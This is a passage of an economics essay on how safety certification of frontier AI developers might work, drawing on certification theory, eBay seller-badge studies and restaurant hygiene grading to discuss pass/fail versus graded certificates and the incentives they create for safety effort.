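Owners will pay such a high fee for the test because of that price. They hope to learn that the picture is by a master, and if the result is bad they still have a picture worth $4,000. If every owner had their picture tested, buyers would treat any picture without a report as a copy, and owners with bad results could no longer count on that $4,000. The laboratory could then charge only $2,000, and it would have to test a third more paintings for the same total revenue.

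A regulator could help buyers learn more by making the report less detailed. Suppose the laboratory may say only whether a picture is by the master. A picture that isn't would sell for $4,000, the average of the values of a pupil's work and a copy, so owners would no longer gain by hiding a bad result. The fee that earns the laboratory the most falls to $2,000, and every owner has their picture tested. The yes-or-no report explains 75% of the variance in value, compared with 56% for the exact report, which some owners don't buy and others hide.

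Asseyer and Weksler see a similar pattern in real markets. Credit ratings have about 20 steps, and only about half of American municipal bonds are sold with a rating. Energy Star, the government's energy-efficiency label, has only a basic pass and a "Most Efficient" distinction, and it has reached 96% of the American dishwasher market. These examples fit the theory but don't prove it, since bonds and dishwashers differ in many other ways. By the measure used earlier, a pass with 96% coverage carries at most 0.24 bits of information, so the coarseness that helps a label spread can eventually make it uninformative.

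The White House accord leaves developers in much the same position as the owners of copies, because they could commission a thorough audit and keep a poor result private. The Illinois law prevents this by requiring publication.

### Who pays, and what nobody knows yet

Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, find that a profit-seeking certifier paid by customers would want to keep them in doubt, even though being paid by customers sounds more independent than being paid by developers.

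Suppose a quarter of the machines on a market are sound and worth $10,000 each, the rest are worth $2,000 each, and a sound machine costs $5,000 to make. If sellers pay for certification, only the makers of sound machines buy a certificate, and they will pay up to $5,000 for it. Buyers then know that every certified machine is sound and every uncertified one is not.

If buyers pay for certification, they use it as an inspection, and they will pay most when they are least sure whether a machine is sound. The certifier's best fee is $2,000. At that fee, all the makers of sound machines and a third of the makers of bad ones ask $6,000. A machine at that price has a 50% chance of being sound, so buyers are as unsure as they can be. They order an inspection two times out of three and otherwise buy without one. If inspections cost the certifier nothing, it earns about half as much as when sellers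 pay, so it would choose to charge sellers.

This defence of seller-paid certification has two limits. Stahl and Strausz leave out the danger that a seller will corrupt the certifier, which is the usual objection to letting companies pay their own auditors. They also find that buyer-paid certification can do more good when a subsidy keeps its price well below cost, as it may with charities and state-funded testers. A publicly funded institute that tested AI models cheaply for customers would have no reason to profit from customers' doubts about the models.

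Most of these models assume that sellers already know everything the certifier could discover. *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) drops this assumption, so that a certifier can both reveal what the seller already knows and run tests that teach everyone something new. The paper proves that a monopoly certifier can maximise its profit by revealing everything the seller knows while producing too little new information.

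In the main example, a product is either good or bad, and each seller knows only the chance that its own product is good. These chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If buyers know a seller's chance, they buy more when it is higher, and a seller with chance *θ* can earn *θ*². The certifier offers certificates at different prices, none of which involves testing. A seller with a 90% chance buys the one that costs 0.81, and a seller with a 30% chance buys the one that costs 0.09. Buyers can see which certificate each seller bought, so they can infer the seller's chance from the price. No seller gains by lying, because a more expensive certificate brings in exactly as much extra revenue as it costs.

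The market creates an average value of 1/4 if the certifier sells everyone the same certificate, 1/3 with the list of prices, and 1/2 if buyers learn the true quality. The certifier could find out the true quality for free, but doing so would reduce its profit. A confident seller gains more from a real test than a doubtful one does, so if the certifier tested doubtful sellers' products, confident sellers would be tempted to buy the same cheap certificate, and the certifier would have to leave them some profit to stop them. When accurate information becomes valuable enough, the certifier starts testing. It tests the most promising sellers most thoroughly and still limits its testing of the least promising ones.

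This result also limits where Lizzeri's applies. In Lizzeri's setting, information about quality changes who gets the money but not what anyone does with the product. If better-informed buyers would use the product differently, a universal certificate is no longer the most profitable one. Information about AI risk would probably change what people do. For example, a hospital might restrict a risky model to office work, and an insurer might refuse to cover it. That makes a certificate that tells buyers nothing less likely, at least where a single certifier can set its prices freely.

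But no AI certifier publishes a price list of this kind, and developers often have not found out what outsiders most need to know. Asking Anthropic how safe it thought it was would not have uncovered the three break-ins. Celik and Strausz suggest minimum standards for tests as a remedy, but warn that harder tests might discourage weaker sellers from applying.

### When developers have to take part

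Most of this theory assumes that sellers can refuse certification, but the largest AI developers may lose that choice under the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act. If every seller in Harbaugh and Rasmusen's example has to accept a grade, exact grades explain all of the variance. Pass/fail grades still leave a quarter of it unexplained, and they no longer make up for that by attracting more applicants.

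Governments seem to behave accordingly. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found grading data for 174 voluntary environmental labels in OECD countries, and only five used exact grades or more than a few levels, whereas all five mandatory labels did. The American government runs a label of each kind for household appliances. Energy Star is voluntary and mostly pass/fail, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives a large appliance's energy use and expected running cost. When Congress told the Federal Trade Commission to consider replacing those figures with star ratings, the commission tested the idea and concluded that consumers learned most from the exact cost. Five mandatory labels are a small sample, but the commission's test is also evidence against the common argument that the public can't cope with detail.

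Political pressure could work as well as a law. Suppose a developer that refuses certification loses *k* in contracts or goodwill. Under exact grading, the marginal seller is then at 2(*c* − *k*) instead of 2*c*, so once *k* reaches *c*, everyone accepts an exact grade. For a large developer, *c* may be small. If being known as the safest developer rather than the riskiest were worth $1 billion, a $20 million audit would put *c* at 0.02. Every developer above the bottom 4% of the scale would then accept an exact grade without any pressure.

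The record so far is less encouraging. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the White House accord, even though it involves no published grade, and Meta declined the EU code. Some companies still seem able to tolerate the consequences of refusing. Since state law may not bind Chinese developers, anyone who wants a single certificate to cover DeepSeek and Alibaba as well as the American companies still has to make it attractive, which remains a reason to use a coarse grade. Honours grading would work better than a bare pass, because it keeps the middling developers in while giving outsiders more information about the best ones.

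Lizzeri's explanation for a universal pass seems unlikely to apply to this industry, because it depends on buyers assuming the worst of anyone without a certificate. Customers have used Microsoft's products for decades and would not think them worthless just because they lacked one. A certifier of frontier developers would also have perhaps eight rich clients, whereas the certifier in Lizzeri's model has many sellers and can set whatever price it likes. If a verifier under the FRONTIER Act passed everyone, it would more plausibly be because it feared losing a client than because it had power over its clients.

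Outsiders also already expect more of some AI developers than of others, which is an argument for a certificate with several levels. Harbaugh and Rasmusen show that when expectations differ in this way, the most informative scheme can be a set of letter grades. A company with a good reputation may not apply for a middling grade that a company with a poor reputation would welcome. Guerra similarly finds that even a profit-seeking monopoly certifier will publish ranked levels, like hotel stars, when buyers can form their own rough estimates of quality.

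Competition between verifiers might help outsiders tell developers apart, since each verifier would propose its own benchmarks. Harbaugh and Rasmusen mention a model in which many certifiers set different bars and every seller chooses the hardest one it can meet, so the choice reveals the seller's quality. This would work for AI only if outsiders knew which verifier was the strictest and rewarded developers for choosing it. Otherwise, a developer would do better to choose the most lenient verifier.

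The standards body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed could instead set its standards too high. A 1979 study by Hayne Leland, included in Guerra's review of earlier research, found that a profession that sets its own standards will probably, though not always, do this. High standards keep out competitors. The founders could choose a standard that all of them meet and that a new laboratory with a tenth of their staff cannot. The certificate would then distinguish members from outsiders, but it would not show which member is safest.

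Mandatory participation would help testing most. Celik and Strausz worry that minimum standards would lead weaker sellers to stay away, but a developer can't do that if the law requires it to take part. The Commerce Department could use its minimum requirements for verifiers under the FRONTIER Act to require tests that no profit-seeking certifier would choose to run, including searches for incidents the developer has never noticed.

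## What a pass/fail bar does to effort on safety

The theory of why certifiers pass almost everyone mostly treats each seller's quality as fixed, but AI developers can change theirs by spending more or less on testing and security. A pass/fail bar gives developers a strong reason to spend more if they are near it, and hardly any reason to if they are far above or below it.

### What one more point of safety is worth

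Suppose a certifier scores each developer on a safety scale. The score is the developer's true level, *s*, plus random noise with a standard deviation of one point, since testers may or may not happen to try the one attack that works. The developer passes if its score reaches the bar, *t*. Its chance of passing is Φ(*s* − *t*), the share of a normal bell curve that lies below *s* − *t*. If the certificate premium is *P*, the developer can expect to gain *P* × Φ(*s* − *t*) from taking the test. The value of a little more safety is the slope of that function:

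marginal gain = *P* × φ(*t* − *s*)

Here φ is the height of the bell curve, which peaks in the middle and falls away quickly on both sides.

| Developer's true level | Chance of passing | Marginal gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points below the bar | 0.1% | Under 0.01*P* |
| 2 points below | 2.3% | 0.05*P* |
| 1 point below | 16% | 0.24*P* |
| At the bar | 50% | 0.40*P* |
| 1 point above | 84% | 0.24*P* |
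| 2 points above | 97.7% | 0.05*P* |
| 3 points above | 99.9% | Under 0.01*P* |

Suppose *P* is $100 million and each point of safety costs $25 million. For a developer at the bar, the gain per point starts above $25 million, so it keeps improving until the gain falls to that amount. This happens 0.97 points above the bar, where it has an 83% chance of passing. A developer that starts two points below the bar should aim for the same level, because getting there costs $74 million and adds $81 million to its expected premium. It would lose money if it stopped after the first steps. A developer that starts three points below would pay $99 million to gain $83 million, so it gives up. *Degrading the Grade* (2026), a paper on university marking, notes that students likewise stop trying when an A takes more effort than it is worth. A developer two points above the bar that can save $25 million for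 each point it drops maximizes its profit by falling back to 0.97 points above.

A more accurate test draws developers closer to the bar. If the noise shrinks to half a point, the marginal gain doubles to 0.80*P* at the bar but falls to 0.11*P* one point above it. Developers up to 3 points below the bar now find it worth trying to pass, up from 2.3, but those that try now stop 0.76 points above it.

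A certifier can also guard against lucky passes. *Delegation Rights* (2026) models a certifier that accepts only AI agents with at least a set probability of meeting the standard. If that probability is 95% and the noise has a standard deviation of one point, the effective bar is 1.64 points above the standard.

A developer that chooses its own bar can set it low enough to have no effect on its safety effort. In an Illinois audit, a developer is almost certain to pass if its own framework requires three points less safety than it already provides, so one more point is worth less than 1% of the premium. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would give developers less freedom to choose their own bar.

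### A stricter badge on eBay

*Certification, Reputation and Entry* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019) models a market with three kinds of seller. Some sellers always offer low quality and some always offer high quality, while strategic sellers can choose between medium quality, which costs them nothing to provide, and high quality, which has a cost. Buyers see only whether a seller has a badge, and pay a price equal to the quality they expect.

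Suppose the three levels of quality are worth 2, 6 and 10, there are equal numbers of each kind of seller, and effort costs strategic sellers anything from 0 to 10. (The full model also includes the cost of entering the market.) With a lax badge that requires a quality of 6, strategic sellers qualify whether or not they make an effort. Products with a badge sell for 8, the average of 6 and 10, and the rest sell for 2. The badge therefore adds 6 to the price, but every strategic seller shirks because buyers couldn't see the result of any effort.

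With a strict badge that requires 10, products with a badge sell for 10 and the rest for about 2.9. Strategic sellers now make the effort if it costs them less than this premium of 7.1, so 71% of them do. The premium has risen only from 6 to 7.1, which matters much less than the fact that a seller now has to make the effort to get it.

eBay made a change of this kind in September 2009, when it replaced its "Powerseller" badge with "Top Rated Seller". Sellers now had to keep low ratings and buyer complaints to roughly 0.5% of transactions each, and the share of sellers with a badge fell from around 10% to about 4%. Hui and colleagues estimated how many badge holders in each of about 400 product categories would fail the new rules. The answer ranged from under 10% to as many as half, so they could compare badly affected categories with mildly affected ones. They measured quality by the share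 of all transactions that led to positive feedback, because the usual score, which ignores silent buyers, was 100% for the median seller.

For every extra 10% of badge holders who lost their badge, between 1.2% and 3% more sellers entered the category over the next three months, depending on how the researchers estimated the loss. This effect faded after six months, but entrants' higher average quality lasted the full year. The improvement was clearest among the best fifth of entrants. The worst entrants seem to have got worse, as the model predicts, though the result was not statistically significant. When good sellers lose their badges, buyers think better of sellers without one, which makes the market more attractive to bad sellers too. A strict certificate for AI developers might similarly make careless newcomers stand out less.

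Existing sellers changed less. Over both the first three months and the first six, only those who lost the badge and regained it within three months clearly improved. In the six-month figures, their quality rose by about 1.2 percentage points for every extra 10% of badge holders affected. In months 7 to 12, sellers who had kept their badge throughout also improved, as did some who had not quickly regained theirs, so effort may have spread more widely than the early results suggest. The new badge also brought a 20% discount on fees and a better position in search results, so some of the extra effort may be a response to larger rewards and not to the higher bar.

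*Raising the Bar* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019), a later draft of the same study, estimates the average gain to consumers at about 2%. Much of the improvement in quality probably came from changes in who was selling. Such changes would help less among frontier AI developers, because there are few of them and new ones rarely appear. A certificate would have to work mainly by changing what existing developers do, and the eBay evidence is weakest on that point.

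### Sellers who aim for the threshold

In February 2016, eBay changed the criteria for the badge. Until then, no more than 2% of a seller's transactions could have a defect, such as negative feedback, a low rating or a buyer's claim. The new rules counted only cancellations by the seller and claims the seller had failed to resolve, with a limit of 0.5%. They also required that no more than 5% of parcels be late according to tracking data.

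*Designing Quality Certificates* (Hui, Jin and Liu, 2022) derives the same marginal-gain formula for this badge, with extra noise from customers' opinions. Under the old rules, sellers in categories with harsh customers had to exceed the bar to be reasonably sure of passing, and some sellers with high costs gave up. The new rules removed much of this noise, so sellers could aim for the bar more precisely.

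Sellers responded quickly, with the biggest improvement in the month after the announcement, well before the new rules took effect. Those who had missed the new limits improved, while those who had been comfortably within them let their performance slip towards the threshold. Hui, Jin and Liu also compared sellers on either side of the limit on late parcels, all of whom already met the limit on defects. Sellers with 5–6% of parcels late cut that rate by 0.46 percentage points relative to those with 4–5%, and by a further 0.31 points once the rules took effect. Their defect rate did not change significantly. The rules changed for every seller at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison.

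The redesign also made the share of sellers with a badge more similar across categories. A clear, achievable standard can therefore lead the worst sellers to improve and the best to slacken, while pooling more sellers under the same badge.

The measures that eBay dropped, such as complaints that an item was not as described, showed no systematic change. This is mildly reassuring, because people often worry that certificate holders will neglect whatever the certifier doesn't measure. Even so, in an interview with Sifat and Alam (2026), *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do*, the researchers advised platforms to watch for deterioration in unmeasured areas and update the criteria when they find it.

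For AI developers, a standard made up of procedures would be a clear target like the 2016 badge. A company can be fairly sure of having the right documents and committees, but less sure of withstanding an attack nobody has thought of. Camboni and Carnehl find that tests of inputs encourage investment but guarantee nothing about the output. The best pass/fail test in their model offers two ways to pass: a high output score, or a lower one combined with enough input. A verifier could pass developers whose models withstand a very demanding attack, as well as developers whose models withstand an easier one and who can show thorough safety work.

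### When coarse grades raise effort

Economists have also found that coarse grades can make people work harder than exact scores do. Dubey and Geanakoplos (2010), in *Grading exams*, study students who care mainly about their class rank. Suppose Ana scores 80 if she coasts, and either 84 or 92 if she works. Ben scores 50 if he coasts and 60 if he works. If the teacher publishes exact scores, Ana always comes first and neither has a reason to work.

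Suppose the teacher instead gives an A for 90 or more, a B for 55 or more and a C for anything lower. If Ben works, Ana can beat him only by working and getting an A; otherwise they tie. If Ana works but misses the A, Ben can tie with her by getting a B. Both have a reason to work, but only because Ana can miss the A. Dubey and Geanakoplos find that when abilities differ widely, the best scheme gives fewer A's than there are top students. A certificate that every developer is sure to get can't motivate anyone in this way. Dubey and Geanakoplos also prove that fixed thresholds work better than grading on a curve if students' scores are independent, which counts against reserving a certificate for, say, the three safest developers.

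Coarse grades can raise effort even when nobody cares about rank. *Incentivizing Agents through Ratings* (Xiao, 2024) considers people who differ in ability, so quality costs some more than others. Suppose a developer of ability *a* pays *q*²/(2*a*) to reach safety level *q*, and earns *q* if outsiders can see that level. It will stop at *q* = *a*. If outsiders see only a pass or a fail, and a developer that fails earns nothing, it will go up to a safety level of 2*a* to pass.

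The table applies this to two industries of four developers each, in which strong developers have an ability of 5 and weak ones an ability of 1. The certifier makes no errors. Each developer's annual chance of a severe incident is 8% at level 0 and halves with each one-point increase in level.

| What outsiders see | Average level: 3 strong, 1 weak | Incidents per century | Average level: 1 strong, 3 weak | Incidents per century |
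|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| Exact levels | 4 | 4.8 | 2 | 12.3 |
| Pass/fail, bar at 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Pass/fail, bar at 10 | 7.5 | 8 | 2.5 | 24 |
| Fail below 2, exact levels above | 4.25 | 2.8 | 2.75 | 6.3 |
| Fail below 2, pass at 2, distinction at 8 | 6.5 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 6 |

All four developers pass when the bar is 2, yet the certificate cuts incidents by three quarters compared with disclosing no information. Whether it does better than disclosing exact levels depends on the industry, because it raises weak developers from 1 to 2 but lets strong ones fall from 5 to 2. In the mostly strong industry, a bar of 10 produces the highest average level but prevents no more incidents than a bar of 2, because the weak developer gives up and causes nearly all the incidents.

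Xiao proves that a pass/fail test maximises average quality when higher levels of ability are steadily more common than lower ones. When higher levels are rarer, the best scheme without randomness is a minimum that everyone reaches, with exact scores above it. If middling ability is scarce enough, a certifier can do better still by only sometimes publishing detailed assessments of those who pass. *Optimal Quality Certification* (2020) also finds that simple schemes such as pass/fail are optimal under standard assumptions. The public has more reason to care about the worst AI developer than about the average one, though average quality is a sensible aim for a school. Xiang Hui makes a similar point about ride-sharing in the American Economic Association's *Market design and third-party certificates* (2023). Passengers don't need a superstar driver, so a platform might do better to lower its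 bar and weed out only the worst.

Certifiers' fees also affect effort. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, find that sellers provide better quality with a certifier than without one, but worse than if buyers could see quality for themselves. A simpler model by Pollrich and Wagner (2013), in *Informational opacity and honest certification*, helps to explain the shortfall. Suppose a sound machine is worth $10,000 and a faulty one nothing, and a maker can raise the chance *e* that its machine is sound by spending $10,000 × *e*². If buyers could see quality, the maker would choose a 50% chance. If they couldn't and there were no certifier, the maker would spend nothing, since buyers would pay the same either way. A certifier that reports quality accurately earns the most by charging $5,000, which takes half of the maker's reward, so the maker chooses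 a 25% chance.

If this certifier passed every machine, no maker would invest in quality, all the machines would be faulty and nobody would pay for a certificate. Lizzeri's 1999 argument for a universal pass therefore depends on quality being fixed. When quality depends on makers' hidden effort, a certifier has a reason to issue informative certificates, but that reason is weaker if most of the harm falls on people other than the buyer.

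A test that nearly everyone passes can still motivate people if slacking would make them fail. In the model in *Sorting and Grading* (2022), when students who work are very likely to pass, the best rule assures a pass to every student who performs well, because employers can then use a fail to detect shirking. So if all the frontier developers hold a certificate, the bar may be having no effect on their safety effort, or it may be keeping all of them from slacking. To tell which, outsiders would need to know whether a developer that halved its safety spending would lose its certificate.

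### Reasons to go beyond the bar

Liability can reward safety well above the bar. In this example, the developer again has a premium of $100 million a year, and its annual chance of a severe incident is 4% at the bar and halves with each point above it. The certificate makes the first point above the bar worth $34 million, the second $14 million and the third $2 million. If the developer also had to pay $1 billion for a severe incident, those points would also cut its expected payments by $20 million, $10 million and $5 million. At an annual cost of $25 million a point, it would stop improving safety about 1.4 points above the bar, compared with 0.97 without liability.

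This works only if the developer expects to pay. A court might be unable to trace the harm to one model, and damages from a real catastrophe could exceed everything the company owns. If the developer faced only the maximum Illinois penalty of $3 million, the third point would save it just $15,000. And if the law treated a certificate as proof of reasonable care, liability would give developers no reason to exceed the bar either. *Delegation Rights* argues for keeping liability, monitoring and suspension after certification, since a noisy test will let some unsafe agents through.

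Reputation works if customers can see differences that the certificate hides. With Energy Star, for example, American shoppers can also look up a refrigerator's running costs. *Bunching with the Stars* (Houde, 2018) shows that manufacturers cluster their products at the level the label requires. *The Incidence of Coarse Certification* (Houde, 2018) simulates the refrigerator market without the label. In the simulation, more models only just meet the legal minimum, but a few go far beyond the label's old requirement to attract shoppers who care about running costs, and overall efficiency rises.

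AI developers' customers have no running-cost figure to look up, so removing a safety certificate would be less likely to start a competition of this kind. Customers also may not read the details that are published. eBay put detailed ratings on each seller's profile page, but fewer than 1% of buyers ever visited it. An AI developer's reputation also can't suffer for an incident that nobody has detected, and Anthropic's break-ins went undetected for months.

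Staff are better placed than customers to notice careless work, and a developer may spend more on safety to keep researchers who would otherwise leave. There is little direct evidence of how strong this pressure is. OpenAI reportedly ignored warnings from its staff, which suggests that managers can resist this pressure. Managers can also go back on voluntary promises, and some developers have already weakened their commitments to pause.

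## Evidence that a certificate loses value as more sellers hold it

The calculations about effort assumed a certificate premium of $100 million a year, however many developers held the certificate. Economists have measured the premium for a seller's badge on eBay's British site and found that it is smaller in categories where more sellers have one. Restaurant hygiene grades are the extreme case, because nearly every restaurant holds the top grade.

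### The same listing with and without a badge

The Top Rated Seller badge also appeared on eBay's British site in September 2009. Buyers could look up a seller's average ratings but not the number of very low ratings, which counted against the seller in awarding the badge. The badge therefore gave buyers information they couldn't easily work out for themselves. eBay reassessed sellers on the 20th of each month, and a seller could gain or lose the badge overnight.

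This allowed Elfenbein and colleagues to compare each seller with itself. Many sellers list the same item repeatedly under the same title and at the same price. If a shop offers a kettle without a badge in early March and an identical kettle with a badge in late March, any difference in sales probably comes from the badge. They used 16.3 million such fixed-price listings, from nearly 23,000 sellers in more than 8,000 product categories.

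About 27% of the listings without a badge ended in a sale. The badge raised that rate by 2.2 percentage points, or 8%. Some of the gain came from eBay showing badge holders more prominently in search results. Without that effect, the gain was 7%. For a typical item, buyers would pay about 89p more if the seller had a badge. Over the first year, the badge brought its holders an extra £26.8 million, or roughly £1,110 each.

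Sellers might also have become more reliable around the time they earned the badge, which would make the badge look more valuable than it was. But the effect was still about 8% among listings that ended within ten days of a change in status, which left sellers little time to improve.

### Why a common badge could be worth more or less

In theory, the badge could be worth either more or less where many sellers had one. If a missing badge looks worst where most sellers have one, a common badge should be worth more. But as Elfenbein and colleagues noted in their 2013 draft, a shortage of badges could also suggest to buyers that a market was full of unreliable sellers, which would make the few badges there worth a lot.

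A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose eBay gives badges only to reliable sellers but misses some of them. In glassware, which often breaks in the post, 20 of 100 sellers are reliable, compared with 80 of 100 in cables.

| Category | Reliable sellers | Sellers with a badge | Chance that a seller without a badge is reliable | What a badge adds to that chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glassware, half of reliable sellers identified | 20 | 10 | 11% | 89 points |
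| Cables, half of reliable sellers identified | 80 | 40 | 67% | 33 points |
| Cables, nine in ten reliable sellers identified | 80 | 72 | 29% | 71 points |

The value of a badge depends on why so many sellers have it. Badges are more common in cables than in glassware because cable sellers are more reliable, so buying cables from a seller without a badge carries little risk. If eBay gets better at identifying reliable cable sellers, badges will become even more common, but each will be worth more because most sellers without one will be unreliable.

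The eBay badge had less effect in categories where it was more common. Its effect was a third smaller in categories where 31% of listings had a badge than in categories where 14% did. Elfenbein and colleagues found that the effect was 2.5 times as large in the quarter of categories where badges were rarest as in the quarter where they were most common. (The 2013 draft put these two effects at 11% and 4%.) If the effect kept falling linearly, it would reach zero once about two thirds of listings had a badge, but this is only a rough estimate because most of the data lie below 31%.

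eBay applied the same criteria in every category, so the researchers' explanation resembles the difference between glassware and cables: badges were rare where reliable service was rare. They did not watch a badge spread through one market. The pattern did survive when they allowed the badge's value to differ between eBay's 33 broad product groups, which makes it less likely that some other difference between, say, electronics and clothing explains it. The tightening of eBay's American badge did change how many sellers held one within each category, but the study of that change mainly measured who entered the market and how well they performed.

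Comparing each seller with itself also means that the study measures how buyers respond to the badge, but not whether badge holders gave better service. Buyers may pay for a certificate that carries no information, as in Lizzeri's model, so a 7% rise in sales is weak evidence that the badge was accurate.

Some of those sales came at other sellers' expense. When the share of listings with a badge rose by 10 percentage points, sellers without one became 0.4 points less likely to make a sale, and the drop was nearly twice as large for sellers who already had one. A badge is therefore worth less to the market as a whole than to any one seller. If every seller gained one at once, much of the benefit each expected would cancel out.

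A shrinking premium could also weaken the incentive to be safe. In the earlier example, a developer exactly at the bar gained $40 million from one more point of safety, which cost $25 million. If the premium fell from $100 million to $40 million, proportionally as much as the value of eBay's badge fell between its rarest and most common categories, that point would bring in only $16 million. No developer would then pay for more safety just to keep the certificate, and some would let their safety slip. The floor effect might fade as the certificate spread, unless customers or the law penalized the loss of a certificate more heavily once most developers had one.

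### What hygiene grades did in Los Angeles

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began turning restaurants' inspection scores into letter grades for display at the door. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. A 2003 study by the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie became the standard example of disclosure that works. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) summarises its main findings. Where cities made display compulsory, inspection scores rose by 4.4 points. Revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%.

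The first two findings fit the theory well, because customers could now see differences in hygiene and restaurants had a reason to improve. However, an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90, so some of the rise in scores may have come from how inspectors graded.

The finding about illness is much weaker. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) uses 26 years of hospital records, compared with five in the original study, along with laboratory reports of infections. Southern California had suffered one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, mostly from contaminated eggs. Cases peaked in 1994 and 1995 and were already falling when Los Angeles introduced its grades. In 1998 the salmonella rate fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which didn't grade restaurants.

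The researchers then reran the original statistical model as if the rest of Southern California had introduced grades in 1998. None of those counties had changed its policy, but the model estimated a fall in admissions there about as large as the one in Los Angeles. When the researchers compared Los Angeles with its neighbours and corrected a flaw in the model, the effect of grades was close to zero.

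Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply. They still find a marked decline in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California, but agree that the decline is not significant relative to the rest of Southern California. The second comparison deserves more weight because it better accounts for the outbreak. Grades in Los Angeles could also have made food safer in nearby counties, which would hide their effect, but Ho and colleagues tested for this and found no significant sign of it.

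Even so, the grades may have prevented some illness. The corrected estimate has a margin of error of roughly 20% either way, and Ho and colleagues warned in an earlier working paper that sounder research designs could miss even a substantial effect. Hospitals in Los Angeles admitted only 351 people for food-related illness in 1998, and a single outbreak can distort numbers that small. Severe AI incidents are far rarer, so a similar study of AI certificates would have even less chance of detecting a benefit.

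### A city where every restaurant gets an A

San Diego has graded its restaurants since 1947. When Ho downloaded the county's records in late 2011, 8,933 of the 8,941 graded restaurants had an A, eight had a B and none had a C. By the measure used earlier, a grade carried about 0.01 bits of information.

In San Diego, 703 establishments had scored exactly 90 and only two had scored 89. Restaurants aiming for 90 would sometimes miss by a point, so the gap suggests that inspectors were helping them reach it. One inspector told a newspaper in 1980 that a restaurant on 89 would usually get a warning. Restaurants could also pay for a new inspection, at $142 an hour. Half of those that scored below 90 were back above it within about a week, and nearly a quarter within a day, so a diner would rarely have seen a B in the window. The restaurants may also have become clean after six decades of grading,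 which would be a large floor effect.

The inspectors' scores were still informative. Of the restaurants that scored at least 95 at one inspection, 80% scored at least 95 at the next, compared with 47% of those that had scored below 95. Earlier scores also predicted later ones among restaurants that had an A both times. San Diego discarded nearly all of this information about hygiene by converting the scores into grades. Diners would have learned much more from a sign showing whether a restaurant had scored at least 95, and this would not have required any extra inspections.

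New York had the opposite problem. Its grades, introduced in July 2010, varied widely between restaurants, but many of the differences were noise, and a restaurant's score in one year did little to predict its cleanliness in the next. Ho suspects that the complexity of the rules was to blame. New York's inspectors worked with a scale of up to 1,286 violation points, compared with 100 in San Diego, which made it hard for two inspectors to score the same kitchen alike. Grading also led the city to move inspectors away from the most hazardous restaurants to settle disputes over grades at safer ones.

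Ho didn't measure whether an A still brought San Diego's restaurants extra customers, so the San Diego evidence is only about the loss of information. The evidence that the premium shrinks comes mainly from eBay.

Where nearly every restaurant is acceptable, marking the exceptions may work better. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports an experiment with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco. Posting hygiene scores on Yelp cut customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to the others. Adding an alert that appeared only for the low scorers cut intentions by a further 9%, even though the scores were already on the site. Restaurants that received an alert were also less likely to get a second one. A certifier of AI developers could publicise refusals and withdrawals as prominently as passes. However, a developer that had failed and quickly passed a retest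 would want the notice taken down, much as San Diego's restaurants replaced their B's.

### How top grades spread

A certifier can make top grades more common by lowering the bar. From 2002, Louisville, Kentucky, required restaurants to score 93 for an A. It lowered the threshold to 90 in January 2011 and to 85 that September, so a restaurant that scored 86 every year would have gained an A without improving. Ho also cites a survey of senior health officials in 45 states, in which officials described political pressure to raise grades.

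Grades can also rise when nobody changes the rules. Apostolos Filippas, John Horton and Joseph Golden documented this in *Reputation Inflation*, a study of an online marketplace where employers hire freelancers and then rate them. Average public ratings rose for years, but employers' private ratings did not rise with them, which suggests that the freelancers had not improved as much as their public ratings implied. Once the platform began showing summaries of the private ratings to other employers, the private ratings started to rise too.

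The researchers attribute the rising ratings to employers' reluctance to harm the people they rate. Four stars is a compliment when the average is three and a half, but it can lose a freelancer work when nearly everyone has five, so even a mildly disappointed employer gives five. This pushes the average up further and makes the next four-star rating more damaging still. The same could happen with a pass/fail certificate. As more developers hold it, a refusal would look worse, and certifiers would become more reluctant to refuse anyone over a borderline result.

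### From thousands of sellers to about six developers

eBay's evidence covers only the early stage of a certificate's spread. The middle half of its categories had badges on between 14% and 31% of listings, which with six developers is roughly the difference between one certified developer and two. It says very little about what happens when the fifth or sixth developer gets a certificate.

AI development is also far more concentrated than most eBay categories. Economists measure concentration by summing the squares of the sellers' percentage market shares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly and 1,667 for six equal firms. The middle half of eBay's categories scored between 118 and 610. Elfenbein and colleagues found that the badge did less for sellers in more concentrated categories, but the size of the drop depended on the form of the equation. Extended to six equal firms, one of their two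 estimates would leave the badge with about a quarter of the effect it had at 118, and the other would leave it with about 70%. Such a wide range is a good reason not to apply eBay's percentages to AI.

On eBay, the badge also helped sellers with little customer feedback more than twice as much as those with the most. For frontier AI developers, customer feedback is a poor substitute for a safety certificate, even though they have hundreds of millions of users between them. A buyer on eBay soon finds out whether a vase arrived in one piece, but a satisfied chatbot user learns almost nothing about the chance of a catastrophe. An informative safety certificate could therefore be more useful to outsiders than eBay's badge was to shoppers.

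The premium may instead come from access to buyers. If a government bought only from certified developers, a certificate could be worth billions to each holder even when all six had one, because a developer that lost it could no longer sell to that government. Developers would then still have an incentive to keep meeting the standard.

San Diego's experience applies more easily to AI developers, because a grade that everyone receives is uninformative whether it has six holders or 9,000. But a certifier could face more pressure to pass everyone when there are only six. A verifier that passed five frontier developers and refused the sixth would be singling out one of the world's most valuable companies, whereas a San Diego inspector who gave a B upset one restaurant out of thousands.

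## Whether certified organisations cause less harm

The eBay study measured how buyers respond to a badge, but did not establish whether badge holders were better than other sellers. The important question about a safety certificate is whether its holders injure fewer workers, have fewer patient deaths or pollute less than organisations without one. Researchers have studied this for factories, chemical plants, hospitals and websites. Their findings range from 20% fewer injuries at workplaces after certification to websites with a privacy seal being more than twice as likely as other sites to be untrustworthy.

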